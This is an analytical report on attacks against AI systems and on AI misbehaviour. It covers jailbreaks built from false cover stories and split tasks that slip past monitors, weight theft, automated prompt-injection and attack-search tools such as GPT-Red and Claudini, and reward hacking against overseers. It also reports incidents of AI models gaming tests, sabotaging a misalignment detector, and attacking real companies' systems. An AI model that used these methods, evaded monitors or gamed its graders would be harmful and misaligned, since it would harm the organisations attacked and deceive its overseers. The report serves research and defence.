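The best-documented state operation is one that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and described that November. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people intervened at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign.

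Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the operators deceived it. They told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was carrying out defensive tests, and they split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its work.

The account comes from Anthropic, whose product was involved, and some security specialists complained that the company had not published the technical details they would need to check it. If the account is right, a well-funded state group attacked a leading model without using mathematical optimisation or needing white-box access. Its cover story was much the same as the criminal's a few months earlier.

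Splitting up the work is still a serious problem for defenders. In Redwood Research's example, monitors that catch 5% of harmful queries have a 99.4% chance of catching an attacker who needs 100. Suppose the attacker divides every query into ten, and each piece looks so harmless that monitors flag only one in 1,000. There are now 1,000 queries, but the chance of catching the attacker drops to

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

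Monitors that look at an account's behaviour as a whole would be better at detecting this kind of attack, and Anthropic did catch this group. Research on recognising a harmful plan from its harmless parts would address the attack more directly than research on strange-looking inputs.

Russian hackers have tried a cruder method, using a malicious script with a comment that did nothing in the program but read like a request for help with a nuclear weapon (Markovic, 2026, *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*). The security company ESET, which reported on the script in August 2026, thinks the hackers hoped that an AI system examining it would react to the comment and stop its analysis. The script came from UAC-0099, a group that typically targets transport and energy organisations and passes access on to Sandworm, hackers with links to Russian military intelligence.

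This is an evasion attack on a malware detector, which academics often study, but the hackers needed to know only that chatbots refuse certain requests. They used that safety measure against the defender. A developer who makes a model quicker to refuse, so that it resists jailbreaks, may also make it easier to evade in this way.

ESET's head of AI, Juraj Janosik, recommends several layers of detection and says that some layers may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. A comment in the script won't affect a program that runs the script in isolation and monitors its behavior. Layered detection suits malware, but it is less useful for an AI assistant that has to read and understand its owner's email, because no simpler tool can do that.

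### Could a state steal the weights?

A state that found a leading model too well guarded to deceive might steal it instead. The usual scale for judging how well a company could prevent such a theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It defines five classes of attacker, based on the people, time and money behind an operation, and five security levels. A company at a given level can probably stop the corresponding class of attacker.

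| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for opportunities | One capable person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals for several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
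| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

Besides having larger budgets, the higher classes can draw on hacking infrastructure they already have and on state powers such as intercepting communications.

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, both companies were at or just below level three on RAND's security scale. A company at that level would probably keep out a criminal syndicate, but a state service making an ordinary effort could well get in. A top-priority operation would have up to a thousand times the budget of the attacks that level three is meant to withstand.

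These levels measure protection against theft, so they are a poor guide to how hard a model is to jailbreak. A company could reach level five and still sell access to a chatbot that anyone can jailbreak. Even complete resistance to jailbreaks wouldn't stop a bribed employee from stealing the model.

### What a thief would do with a model

On one reading of this record, states will nearly always have easier options than optimising inputs. They can lie to a model, as the group in Anthropic's account did, or steal it. A thief who only wants the model's help can retrain the stolen copy until it stops refusing, so the developer would have done better spending money on guarding the weights than on making refusals reliable.

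This argument is convincing for a state that wants to use a model, but a state might also want to attack other people's copies of it. Suppose a government ministry runs an email assistant on a model that a foreign service has stolen. The service can use its own copy to search for hidden instructions that would make the assistant forward confidential files. It can use gradients and make millions of attempts without querying the ministry's assistant, so the ministry can't detect the search or ban whoever is running it. Once the service finds instructions that work reliably, it can send them to the assistant in a single email.

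An intelligence service that stole the weights of a model used by a ministry would have almost exactly the powers that researchers assume. Most systems in Grosse and colleagues' survey gave outsiders neither the weights nor many queries, but a service with stolen weights could query its own copy without limit. It would mainly lack knowledge of the ministry's own instructions and filters, which it might have to guess.

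Anyone can use the weights of an open model to develop attacks without having to steal them. But if Herley's argument is right, criminals would probably bother only if one attack worked on many companies.

A service that can mount such an attack may still have better options. If a plainly written injection fools the assistant, the service has no need for anything more sophisticated. It might also start with skilled people, who as of 2025 still outperformed automated methods. The optimised attack becomes worth the effort when simple injections fail and the service can't risk being caught trying several. Flame's makers were in a similar situation, since they wanted it to spread quietly among carefully chosen targets and the easy route did not work on newer versions of Windows.

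The absence of known attacks of this kind so far is only weak evidence that criminals and states will not take them up. Flame apparently used a flexible MD5 collision less than three years after the 2007 paper on them, but nobody found out for more than two further years. The best-known gradient-based jailbreak for language models dates from July 2023, so on the same timetable a state could have begun using something like it in 2026 without anyone knowing until 2028. As Spectre shows, the wait can also be much longer, or the attack may never become worth using.

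The case for preparing for attacks by states is therefore strongest for valuable AI agents that read material from outsiders and run on open or poorly guarded weights. White-box tests of prompt injection closely match this threat. Tests that allow an attacker only invisible changes to a photograph are a weaker match, because nothing in the record suggests that a state would keep to that limit.

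## Whether AI systems make strong attacks cheap

Herley's explanation for why most feasible attacks never happen depends on skilled work being expensive. If an AI system could do that work for a few dollars, ordinary criminals might profit from methods that now make sense only for an intelligence service. Anyone measuring this has to count everything an attack requires, because an attack that uses few queries can still take hours of human effort, as happened in the 2021 phishing contest.

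### Two kinds of automated attacker

A language model can write attacks. Someone gives it a goal, such as making an email assistant forward a private file, and it writes a message, reads the assistant's response and tries again. The messages are mostly readable text, and the attacker only needs to query the target or a similar system. An ordinary model can do this, but developers can also train one to attack by rewarding it whenever an attack works.

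An AI agent can also improve the search algorithms behind mathematical attacks. These algorithms typically add a short string of text to a request and use the target model's gradients to change it piece by piece, until the model is likely to produce the output the attacker wants. The agent writes, tests and revises the program that searches for the string.

A model that writes attacks starts afresh with each new target, though each attempt may be very cheap. A better search algorithm takes some effort to discover, but afterwards anyone with a copy can run it on any model whose weights they have. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper about a model that writes attacks, notes that the search algorithms often need white-box access and many queries, and that their results are hard to transfer to new models.

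### Breaking published defences

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a robustness researcher's job an AI agent could do. They collected 75 defences against adversarial images. For 51, they used real research code, which is often untidy and poorly documented. The other 24 came from a self-study course that had rewritten known defences to make them easy to analyse. The agent could read each defence's code and had to write a program that altered 1,000 images within the usual limits on how much each image may change. An attack succeeded if it cut the model's accuracy to less than half its ordinary level.

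In the first version of their paper, from March, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported best scores of 21% on the real defences and 75% on the exercises, each achieved by a different model. They reported higher scores in the version published that July.

| Attacker | Real defences broken | Exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
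| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

Most of the failures were mainly programming problems and had little to do with adversarial examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form and obtained gradients from 22, but it broke only 11. None of the models in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a software library, because they kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Agents have become much better programmers since mid-2025, so the scores probably understate what they can do now.

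The attacks were already cheap, with model fees ranging from $0.51 per defence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 for OpenAI's o1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke six of the real defences, at about $4 each. Carlini, who needs up to two days to judge a defence for an image classifier, would cost far more, but he would also break many that the agent couldn't. The $4 covers only the part of the expert's work that is easiest to automate, and few criminals would benefit from breaking an image defence.

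### Agents that improve the search

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave agents a more open-ended task. Claude Opus 4.6 received working code for 33 earlier attack methods, their scores, and a program that tested any new method with a fixed amount of computation. The agent studied the results, wrote a new method, tested it, and repeated this about 100 times. People stepped in only if the agent got stuck or began to cheat.

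One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that companies can use to filter harmful messages before they reach a chatbot. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best earlier method got 48% of these past the filter, while two separate runs of the agent produced methods that got 75% and 80% past it. The earlier methods came closer to their goal on the request used for development, but worked less well on new ones.

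An earlier abstract by Panfilov and colleagues reported a 40% success rate for the agent's best method and at most 10% for existing methods. The gap was about 30 percentage points in both versions, but the agent's success rate was four times the best existing rate in the earlier version and less than twice that rate in the later one. The agent found better methods in both versions, but the size of the improvement evidently depends a good deal on how the researchers set up the test.

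In the other main experiment, the agent practised on the artificial task of making three small open models output random sequences of text. The researchers then used the resulting methods for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist such attacks. The agent's best method succeeded on all 50 test instructions. The best earlier method reached 82%, even after a standard program had tuned its settings.

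This matters because a method developed against one model may only exploit that model's peculiarities. An attacker would then have to pay to develop a new method after every update, or for every company's model. The agent had never practised on SecAlign or on prompt injection, so its methods seem to be better at searching in general, and one run of the agent could lower the cost of attacking many models. However, the researchers reused only the program, and still had to run it on SecAlign itself, with access to the weights, to find strings that worked. They allowed each attack 10^18 arithmetic operations. At the speeds AI chips reach in practice, that takes roughly one to three hours on a single chip and costs a few dollars in rental fees.

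The improvement was also uneven. Panfilov and colleagues score methods by a loss that falls towards zero as the model becomes certain to produce the attacker's text. Across five small models, the agent's best methods averaged 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned earlier method. But on one of the five, Llama-2-7B, a tuned version of a 2023 method scored 3.05, better than the 4.49 scored by the agent's strongest method for SecAlign.

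Most of the progress came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stalled search moving again. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that their set-up, which made the agent test a complete attack each time, left little room for the smaller experiments that lead people to new ideas. A recombined method that works is just as useful to a criminal as an original one.

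The agents still needed supervision. Late in one run, Claude began to game the test, such as by using a longer string than the rules allowed and by starting each search from the best string so far. Its score on the practice request improved greatly, but the methods did not work well on new requests, so someone who didn't notice the gaming would have ended up with a worse attack.

### Models that learn to attack

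OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack the agent in its Atlas web browser. The attacker proposed a prompt injection, and a simulator showed how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning. The attacker could revise the injection several times before submitting it, and training rewarded it for success. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asked the agent only for an out-of-office reply, but an email in the user's inbox led the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive.

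OpenAI said that the attacker found strategies that its human testers had not, and that it had already given all Atlas users a version of the agent trained to resist them. It did not disclose how often the attacks succeeded, how much computation the training took, or how much more robust the new version was, so outsiders couldn't tell whether this was a major advance or a modest one. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, who thought that such testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem of an agent that is unclear about whose instructions to follow.

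Wallace and colleagues supplied many of the missing details in July 2026, when they described a stronger attacker called GPT-Red. They trained it alongside a varied group of defenders, rewarding the attacker for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. With a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on one narrow kind of attack, but a larger group made it look for each model's particular weakness. The training used about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the same stage of training its main models.

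The researchers gave GPT-Red a fairly realistic threat model. It could change one item that the defender read, such as a web page or an email, and send the defender a limited number of queries. But it sometimes had access to everything the defender did after reading the attack, and often to the probabilities behind the defender's output, which a real attacker would rarely have.

Wallace and colleagues then tried GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the post that announced the work, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human contestants in 13%. As recently as 2025, skilled people still outperformed automated methods. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

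GPT-Red also attacked a live AI system that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the system to sell an expensive item for 50 cents, order a new product and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI doesn't share GPT-Red, and few criminals could pay for that much training, but they might not need a specially trained model. In the contest scenarios, GPT-5.5, a general model without GPT-Red's special training, roughly matched the human contestants when it had one attempt and no access to the defender. It did considerably better when it could test its attacks. A commercial model may refuse to help a criminal, but people can retrain an open model not to refuse. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports growing concern among researchers about cheaper models in general.

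Other tests show that attackers succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested three attacking models against three defending models in 21 scenarios. In the first round, the attackers succeeded at most 1% of the time. When they could study the defender's responses and try up to 15 times, they succeeded in 7.9 to 16.8% of cases. A program can keep trying for as long as somebody pays to run it, while a human expert might lose patience after a few failures.

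However, automation does not always produce a stronger attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) examined five defences that had stopped nearly all of a fixed set of prompt injections. Its automated attacker adapted to each defence and got past four of them to some extent, but not the fifth, which relies on rules for the whole system. *APEX* (2026), a paper on another defence, tested the same attacker on an agent that used a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found that the attacker did little better than the original fixed attacks. *APEX* treats this as a result about one attack and one model, but it is a reason not to assume that an automated attacker that works in one paper will work everywhere.

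Companies also still pay for human skill. In October, Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan was offering $300,000 in prizes to people who could break AI agents. A month earlier, in CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, had talked about training AI attackers with reinforcement learning. Fredrikson has a commercial reason to think people are still useful, since his company runs contests for human attackers, but the prize money suggests that the company doesn't regard automated attackers as a full replacement.

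### What a cheaper attempt changes

A simple model shows which targets become worth attacking as attempts get cheaper. Suppose that each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability s. The attacker then needs 1/s attempts on average. Finding a suitable victim and turning a success into money costs a further m. The attack pays if the victim is worth more than

$$V_{\min} = \frac{k}{s} + m$$

Suppose s is 1%, m is $200, 1,000 targets are worth at least $5,200 each, and targets worth half as much are twice as common. These numbers are invented for illustration.

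| Cost of one attempt | Cost of attempts per success | Smallest target worth attacking | Number of such targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $5,000 | $5,200 | 1,000 |
| $5 | $500 | $700 | about 7,400 |
| $0.50 | $50 | $250 | 20,800 |
| $0.05 | $5 | $205 | about 25,400 |

When the cost of an attempt falls from $50 to $0.50, the number of targets worth attacking rises about 21-fold. A further fall to $0.05 adds only 22%, because most of the attacker's costs then come from finding victims and collecting the money. Herley considers these the hardest parts of many crimes, so cheap attempts alone would not make everyone a target. AI systems may also reduce these other costs, and the number of targets would then keep growing.

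Defenders can run the same tools first and fix what they find. If this cuts the attacker's success rate from 1% to 0.1%, the smallest target worth attacking rises from $250 to $700 at $0.50 an attempt, which cancels out the last tenfold fall in price. At $0.05 an attempt, it rises only from $205 to $250. A company that faces ordinary criminals may then do better to make the rest of the crime expensive, for example by delaying payments so that it can reverse them. It can also keep the price of attempts up by banning attackers quickly enough that each attempt costs them a new $5 account, in which case cheaper AI makes almost no difference. This doesn't work against someone who practises on their own copy of the model, or who wants to do damage rather than make money.

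In a test on ordinary software, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 search 2,849 smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, for unreported flaws. In a simulation, both models found two flaws and wrote attacks worth $3,694. GPT-5's fees came to $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, so an attacker using it would have made $218. Paying a human expert to examine every contract would have lost money, because 2,847 of them yielded nothing. If GPT-5's fees halved, the profit would rise to $1,956, about nine times as much.

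Smart contracts are unusually good targets because a successful attack produces money directly, so m is close to zero. Most attacks on AI models lack this advantage, but an attack on an AI agent that can make payments would be similar.

### Whether published attacks help attackers or defenders more

One experiment in *Claudini* bears directly on whether researchers should publish attacks. Panfilov and colleagues reran their agents with only one older attack method to start from, instead of all 33. As before, a lower loss means a better attack.

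| Agent | Best loss with all 33 methods | Best loss with one method |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

For comparison, automatically tuning the published methods gave a best result of 1.41. Without the collection, neither agent did as well as the best published method with adjusted settings. These agents evidently depended heavily on earlier human work, and attack research did help them.

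The agents that started with one method still had internet access, so they could read the published papers. Claude found one relevant method online and used it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the method it already had. But neither had a collection of working code with a score for each method. The experiment therefore suggests that gathering and implementing published attacks makes a large difference. It doesn't measure what would have happened if the attacks had never been published, though the agents would presumably have done even worse.

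A year earlier, such material had been less useful to agents. In *AutoAdvExBench*, giving agents the paper describing a known attack on a defence did not significantly improve their success rate. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet sophisticated enough to make full use of it. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. But published attacks probably become more useful to automated attackers as agents improve, so older judgements about the risk of publishing may need revision.

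Panfilov and colleagues released all their methods and code. They argue that the vulnerabilities exist anyway, that secrecy only helps attackers who would find them regardless, and that the methods are of limited use to criminals because the methods need white-box access. Their own experiment weakens the argument about secrecy, since the agents were much worse at finding strong methods without the collection. An attacker with ordinary skills might not have found them for some time.

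The point about white-box access is stronger. If a company keeps its model's weights secret, only the company can run the new methods on that model, so publication helps it more than it helps outsiders. The company uses this advantage well if it then trains the model against the attacks it finds. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-Red, and Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's success rate in the contest scenarios fell below 4% against GPT-5.6. The advantage shrinks if attacks developed on open models also work on closed ones, and CyberScoop's interview with Fredrikson mentions jailbreaks from small open models that worked on leading systems.

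Attackers have the same access to an open model as its developer. This is most dangerous for a company that uses one as its filter or email assistant, because an attacker can practise on an identical copy. Both main targets in *Claudini* were open models of this kind.

Researchers could reduce this risk by describing a new attack immediately and releasing the code later. The researchers who forged a certificate authority using MD5 in 2008 waited about six months before releasing their code. The delay made sense because companies had a safer hash function to switch to. A company that relies on an open filter could use the time to add other checks or replace the model, but only if it knows about the attack and has somebody who can act on the warning. Delay also makes it harder for defenders to test their work. Panfilov and colleagues want every new defence tested with an automated search for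 attacks before anyone believes it works, and academics without a large company's resources can't run a good search unless somebody shares the code.

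## Whether misaligned AI systems should be treated as attackers

GPT-Red attacks other models because OpenAI rewards it for success. Developers may also unintentionally reward ordinary models for fooling another model. People can't read every answer a model gives during training, so developers often use an overseer model to score the answers. The model being trained can then earn a high score by exploiting any mistake the overseer makes.

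FAR.AI's 2023 essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, bases its concern about robustness on this problem. The argument has four steps:

1. Many alignment methods, which aim to make a model do what its developers intend, use an overseer model to train or check it.
2. Training makes an answer more common if it scores highly.
3. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the overseer overrates it, and training rewards both equally.
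4. Training therefore searches for the overseer's errors, even if no system or person intends harm.

If Q(y) is the true quality of an answer y and e(y) is the overseer's error, training looks for

$$\max_{y}\;\big[\,Q(y)+e(y)\,\big]$$

Training a model to raise its score resembles the search that an attacker runs against an image classifier. But training rewards a higher score whether it comes from better work or from an error in the scoring. The model improves when better work is the easiest way to raise its score, but when finding a large scoring error is easier, its work gets worse while its scores go up, which researchers call reward hacking.

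### A reward model with one error

Suppose one in every 1,000 of a model's answers is confident nonsense with a true quality of 0, to which the overseer gives a score of 12. The other answers range evenly in quality from 0 to 10, and the overseer scores them perfectly. A simple way to optimise the score is to have the model write n answers and keep the highest-scoring one. This selects a nonsense answer whenever at least one appears, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

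| Answers to choose from | Chance that nonsense wins | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.1 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 11.3 | 3.7 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 12.0 | 0.1 |

This overseer looks excellent on random answers, with an average error of only 0.012 points. A little optimisation nearly doubles the quality of the answers. Heavy optimisation makes almost all of them nonsense, but a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress throughout.

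Developers often limit the damage by penalising a model for moving far from its original behaviour. Under the usual penalty, the best-scoring model gives each answer with probability

$$p(y)\;\propto\;p_0(y)\,e^{S(y)/\beta}$$

where p₀ is the original probability, S is the overseer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. In the example, nonsense makes up 1.4% of answers when β is 2, but 52% when β is 0.5 and over 99% when it is 0.25. The strong penalty keeps average quality at about 8, so the flawed overseer is still useful. The cost is that the model can't move far beyond what it could already do.

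### Pressure without intent

Nothing in this example is trying to deceive anyone. Shlegeris called training a blind process because it doesn't search for dangerous models. But training does search for high scores, so the overseer faces something much like an attacker. Users then get whatever errors the search happened to find, many of which are harmless, such as a preference for long answers.

Deliberate deception requires much more, because the model would need aims of its own, recognise that an overseer was judging it, and behave well to protect those aims. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking, which falls between these extremes. A reward-seeking model adjusts its behaviour to whatever it believes its grader rewards. A model can hack rewards without doing this, for instance by learning a habit of skipping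 difficult tests.

The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. For the second copy, they swapped the two preferences. They then measured

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

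where rate is how often the model uses style f, G is what the grader rewards and D is what the other authority prefers. A single copy would prove little, because it might adopt a style just from reading about it so often.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run, before any safety training. The grader gap grew during training, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. In another test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise not to use a certain tool. What the model believed the grader rewarded affected the late version's honesty much more than the early version's.

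The measure also gave a sensible result on a model that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. That model's average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

This evidence comes from one run without safety training, and the measure can't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim. Still, it suggests that blind optimization pressure can make a model behave more like an adaptive attacker. If developers correct one error in the overseer, a model with a fixed habit of exploiting that error stops benefiting from it, but a reward-seeking model may look for another error.

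### Which methods put pressure on the overseer

FAR.AI rated several alignment methods on how able the trained system would be to exploit its overseer and how much incentive the method gives it to do so. FAR.AI called the ratings subjective, and they are not based on measurements.

| Method | Ability to exploit the overseer | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the scores of a reward model | Medium | High | High |
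| AI systems that help people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating examples of human behaviour | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, strengthened by letting the model consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools for testing or inspecting a finished model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The first two methods create a strong incentive because training directly maximises the overseer's approval. A model that learns by imitation only has to match its examples, but this limits it to roughly human ability. A model that consults copies of itself has good information about its own weaknesses, but it has an incentive to avoid questions that would mislead the copies. An error in one copy can spread to the rest.

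Testing tools don't supply a training signal, so training puts less pressure on a model to fool them. Some of that pressure returns if developers restart or adjust training whenever a tool finds a problem, because they then keep the models that pass.

The ratings of ability seem most likely to go out of date, because models have improved so much since 2023. The ratings of incentive depend on the method and should last longer. They have also become more important, since Højmark and colleagues report that every leading developer is expanding the kind of training in the first row. FAR.AI doubted that better overseers would stop making exploitable errors, partly because its researchers had beaten superhuman Go programs.

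Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had made a more general case for worst-case performance in 2018. He argued that good average performance is not enough for a powerful system, because a single rare failure could do irreversible damage. The essay *The Hammer and the Nuke* accepts the connection but thinks that much robustness research won't help with alignment. It considers a model that can alter its own reward, and compares two problems:

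$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}[R+\nu]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{\pi}\max_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}[R+\nu]$$

Robustness research usually deals with an attacker who distorts the intended reward in the way that hurts the model most. A different problem arises when the model itself chooses the distortion that benefits it most. A model that is robust to an attacker may still tamper with its own reward, so *The Hammer and the Nuke* recommends methods that can prove a model's behaviour does not depend on the reward channel.

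That seems right about tampering, but an overseer can also misjudge an ordinary answer without any tampering. In that case the overseer needs worst-case robustness in the usual sense, because another system chooses its inputs.

### Reward hacking in recent models

Developers can now look for this behaviour in their own training records. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a classifier had flagged roughly 2 to 4% of training episodes in five recent models as cases where the model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and acted against it. In 42% of the flagged episodes for Claude Mythos 5, the model reasoned that the tests would not check for the violation, and in another 15.5% it guessed what the answer key contained. The model therefore sometimes reasoned explicitly about how the grader worked, rather than only stumbling on errors.

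However, the trend does not support the simplest version of FAR.AI's argument, that more optimisation always leads to more exploitation. During training, the share fell from 3.4% to 2.0% in Mythos 5 and stayed roughly level in three of the other models. This may be partly because Anthropic monitors its training tasks and fixes or removes many of the flawed ones.

Reward hacking can also lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. The Decoder described a 2025 Anthropic study in which a model that had learned to cheat also wrote a weaker tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid detection. After training on human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming, where people would be less likely to notice. Anthropic next tried telling the model during training that cheating was allowed.

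Anthropic later compared eight ordinary models with a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to hack rewards. Each model got a task that it couldn't complete honestly and that gave it an incentive to attack a simulated copy of the website Hugging Face. The modified model attacked the site in 38% of runs (margin of error about 26 to 52%), and the ordinary models never did.

In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is good news, but if models can tell when someone is testing them, the lower rate may not hold outside tests. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model may do very well in alignment tests because it works out what the tests reward.

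### When fresh human feedback is enough

One objection to FAR.AI's argument is that an overseer only has to be right about the answers the current model gives, not about every possible answer. As the model changes, people can rate its new answers and retrain the overseer on them, correcting errors soon after the model begins to exploit them. On this view, a fragile overseer makes training more expensive, because people have to supply more ratings, but not dangerous.

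The example above shows why this often works. When the model chooses from 100 answers, it picks nonsense 9.5% of the time. People who checked 50 of its choices would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one nonsense answer. They could then correct the overseer and return to a version of the model from before it learned the trick.

FAR.AI replies that the model may find the overseer's errors faster than people can correct them, or may learn to fool people as well. The first problem gets worse if there are thousands of separate errors and each correction fixes only one. The second is most serious when the model does work that people can't judge.

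The harm a single mistake can do also matters. If one answer in 100,000 is harmful, checking 50 answers gives only a 0.05% chance of finding a harmful one. Those odds are tolerable when the mistake is a bad email summary, but not when an agent could destroy a company's records. Human feedback is therefore a good answer to the argument when mistakes are minor, common and easy to recognise, but it is not enough for a developer who has to prevent even one failure.

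### Whether alignment needs an unbeatable grader

Alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that alignment need not rely on a grader that withstands optimisation. He objected to building a system whose goal is to get a high evaluation, because such a system has a reason to look for the evaluator's mistakes. A system whose goal is to do the work well has no such reason, just as parents who want a healthy child have no reason to look for ways to fool the doctor.

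Such a system is hard to obtain from a process that rewards high scores. In the o3 run, training moved the model towards caring about the grader. This result doesn't refute Turner's argument, since that run had no safety training and one run can't show what all training must do. If the overseer is right about most of the answers a model tries early on, the model may acquire good aims before it discovers any of the overseer's large errors, and then have no motive to exploit them. The overseer must still be fairly reliable, but that is a much weaker requirement than withstanding every possible answer.

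Quintin Pope objected in 2023 that computer security is a poor analogy for alignment. A bank will face thieves no matter how well it treats its customers, but a developer faces a hostile model only if training has already gone wrong. Worst-case thinking may then lead researchers to reject methods that would work well when there is no opponent.

A defender of the analogy can answer that the search for the overseer's errors begins in training, before any model has hostile aims. Developers also can't easily tell whether training has gone wrong, because a reward-seeking model and an aligned one may behave identically while a grader is watching. But Pope's objection identifies a real advantage, which is that developers decide how strongly to optimise, can inspect the model as they do, and can go back to an earlier version. Nobody has comparable control over a foreign intelligence service. The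 analogy with security therefore seems reasonable for the overseer, which faces a search for its weaknesses, but weaker for alignment as a whole.

### How many attempts a misaligned system would get

A model that did set out to deceive its developers would have a problem that most outside attackers don't have. If they caught it, they could shut it down or retrain it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s and gets the system caught with probability c, and the system keeps trying until one or the other happens. Its chance of success is

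$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-s-c)^k\,s=\frac{s}{s+c}$$

With s at 1% and c at 20%, this is about 4.8%. An outside attacker who had the same 1% chance per attempt and opened a new account after every ban would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* makes a similar concession about a final inspection before release, which a model could not practise against and might know little about.

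However, training provides the practice that a deployed system lacks. By the time of its release, a model may have had a huge number of its answers scored, and every copy shares what it learned. It can therefore learn a lot about one overseer's errors before deployment without risking anything. Developers can reduce this advantage by keeping some checks entirely out of training. The calculation also depends on people recognising an attempt and responding to it.

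### What Claude models did during security tests

The most detailed public evidence about misbehaviour outside a simulation comes from four incidents in which Claude models entered real companies' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of them in July, and Anthropic assessed all four in September. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, so a misbehaving system may get more attempts than the calculation above suggests.

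All four incidents took place in exercises built by the same outside company. In each one, a model was told to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of data. It was also told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, which is standard in such tests.

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all owned by security companies that scan new packages. One machine leaked login details, which the model used to enter its owner's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as covered by the exercise. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target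 as real, but usually continued when researchers reran it from earlier points.

In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked because they believed everything was simulated. It later tested this explanation by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the systems were real in about 1% of its actions. Further hints that the target was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but didn't clearly change what it did. It abandoned its original route only when the evidence explicitly placed the target on the public internet.

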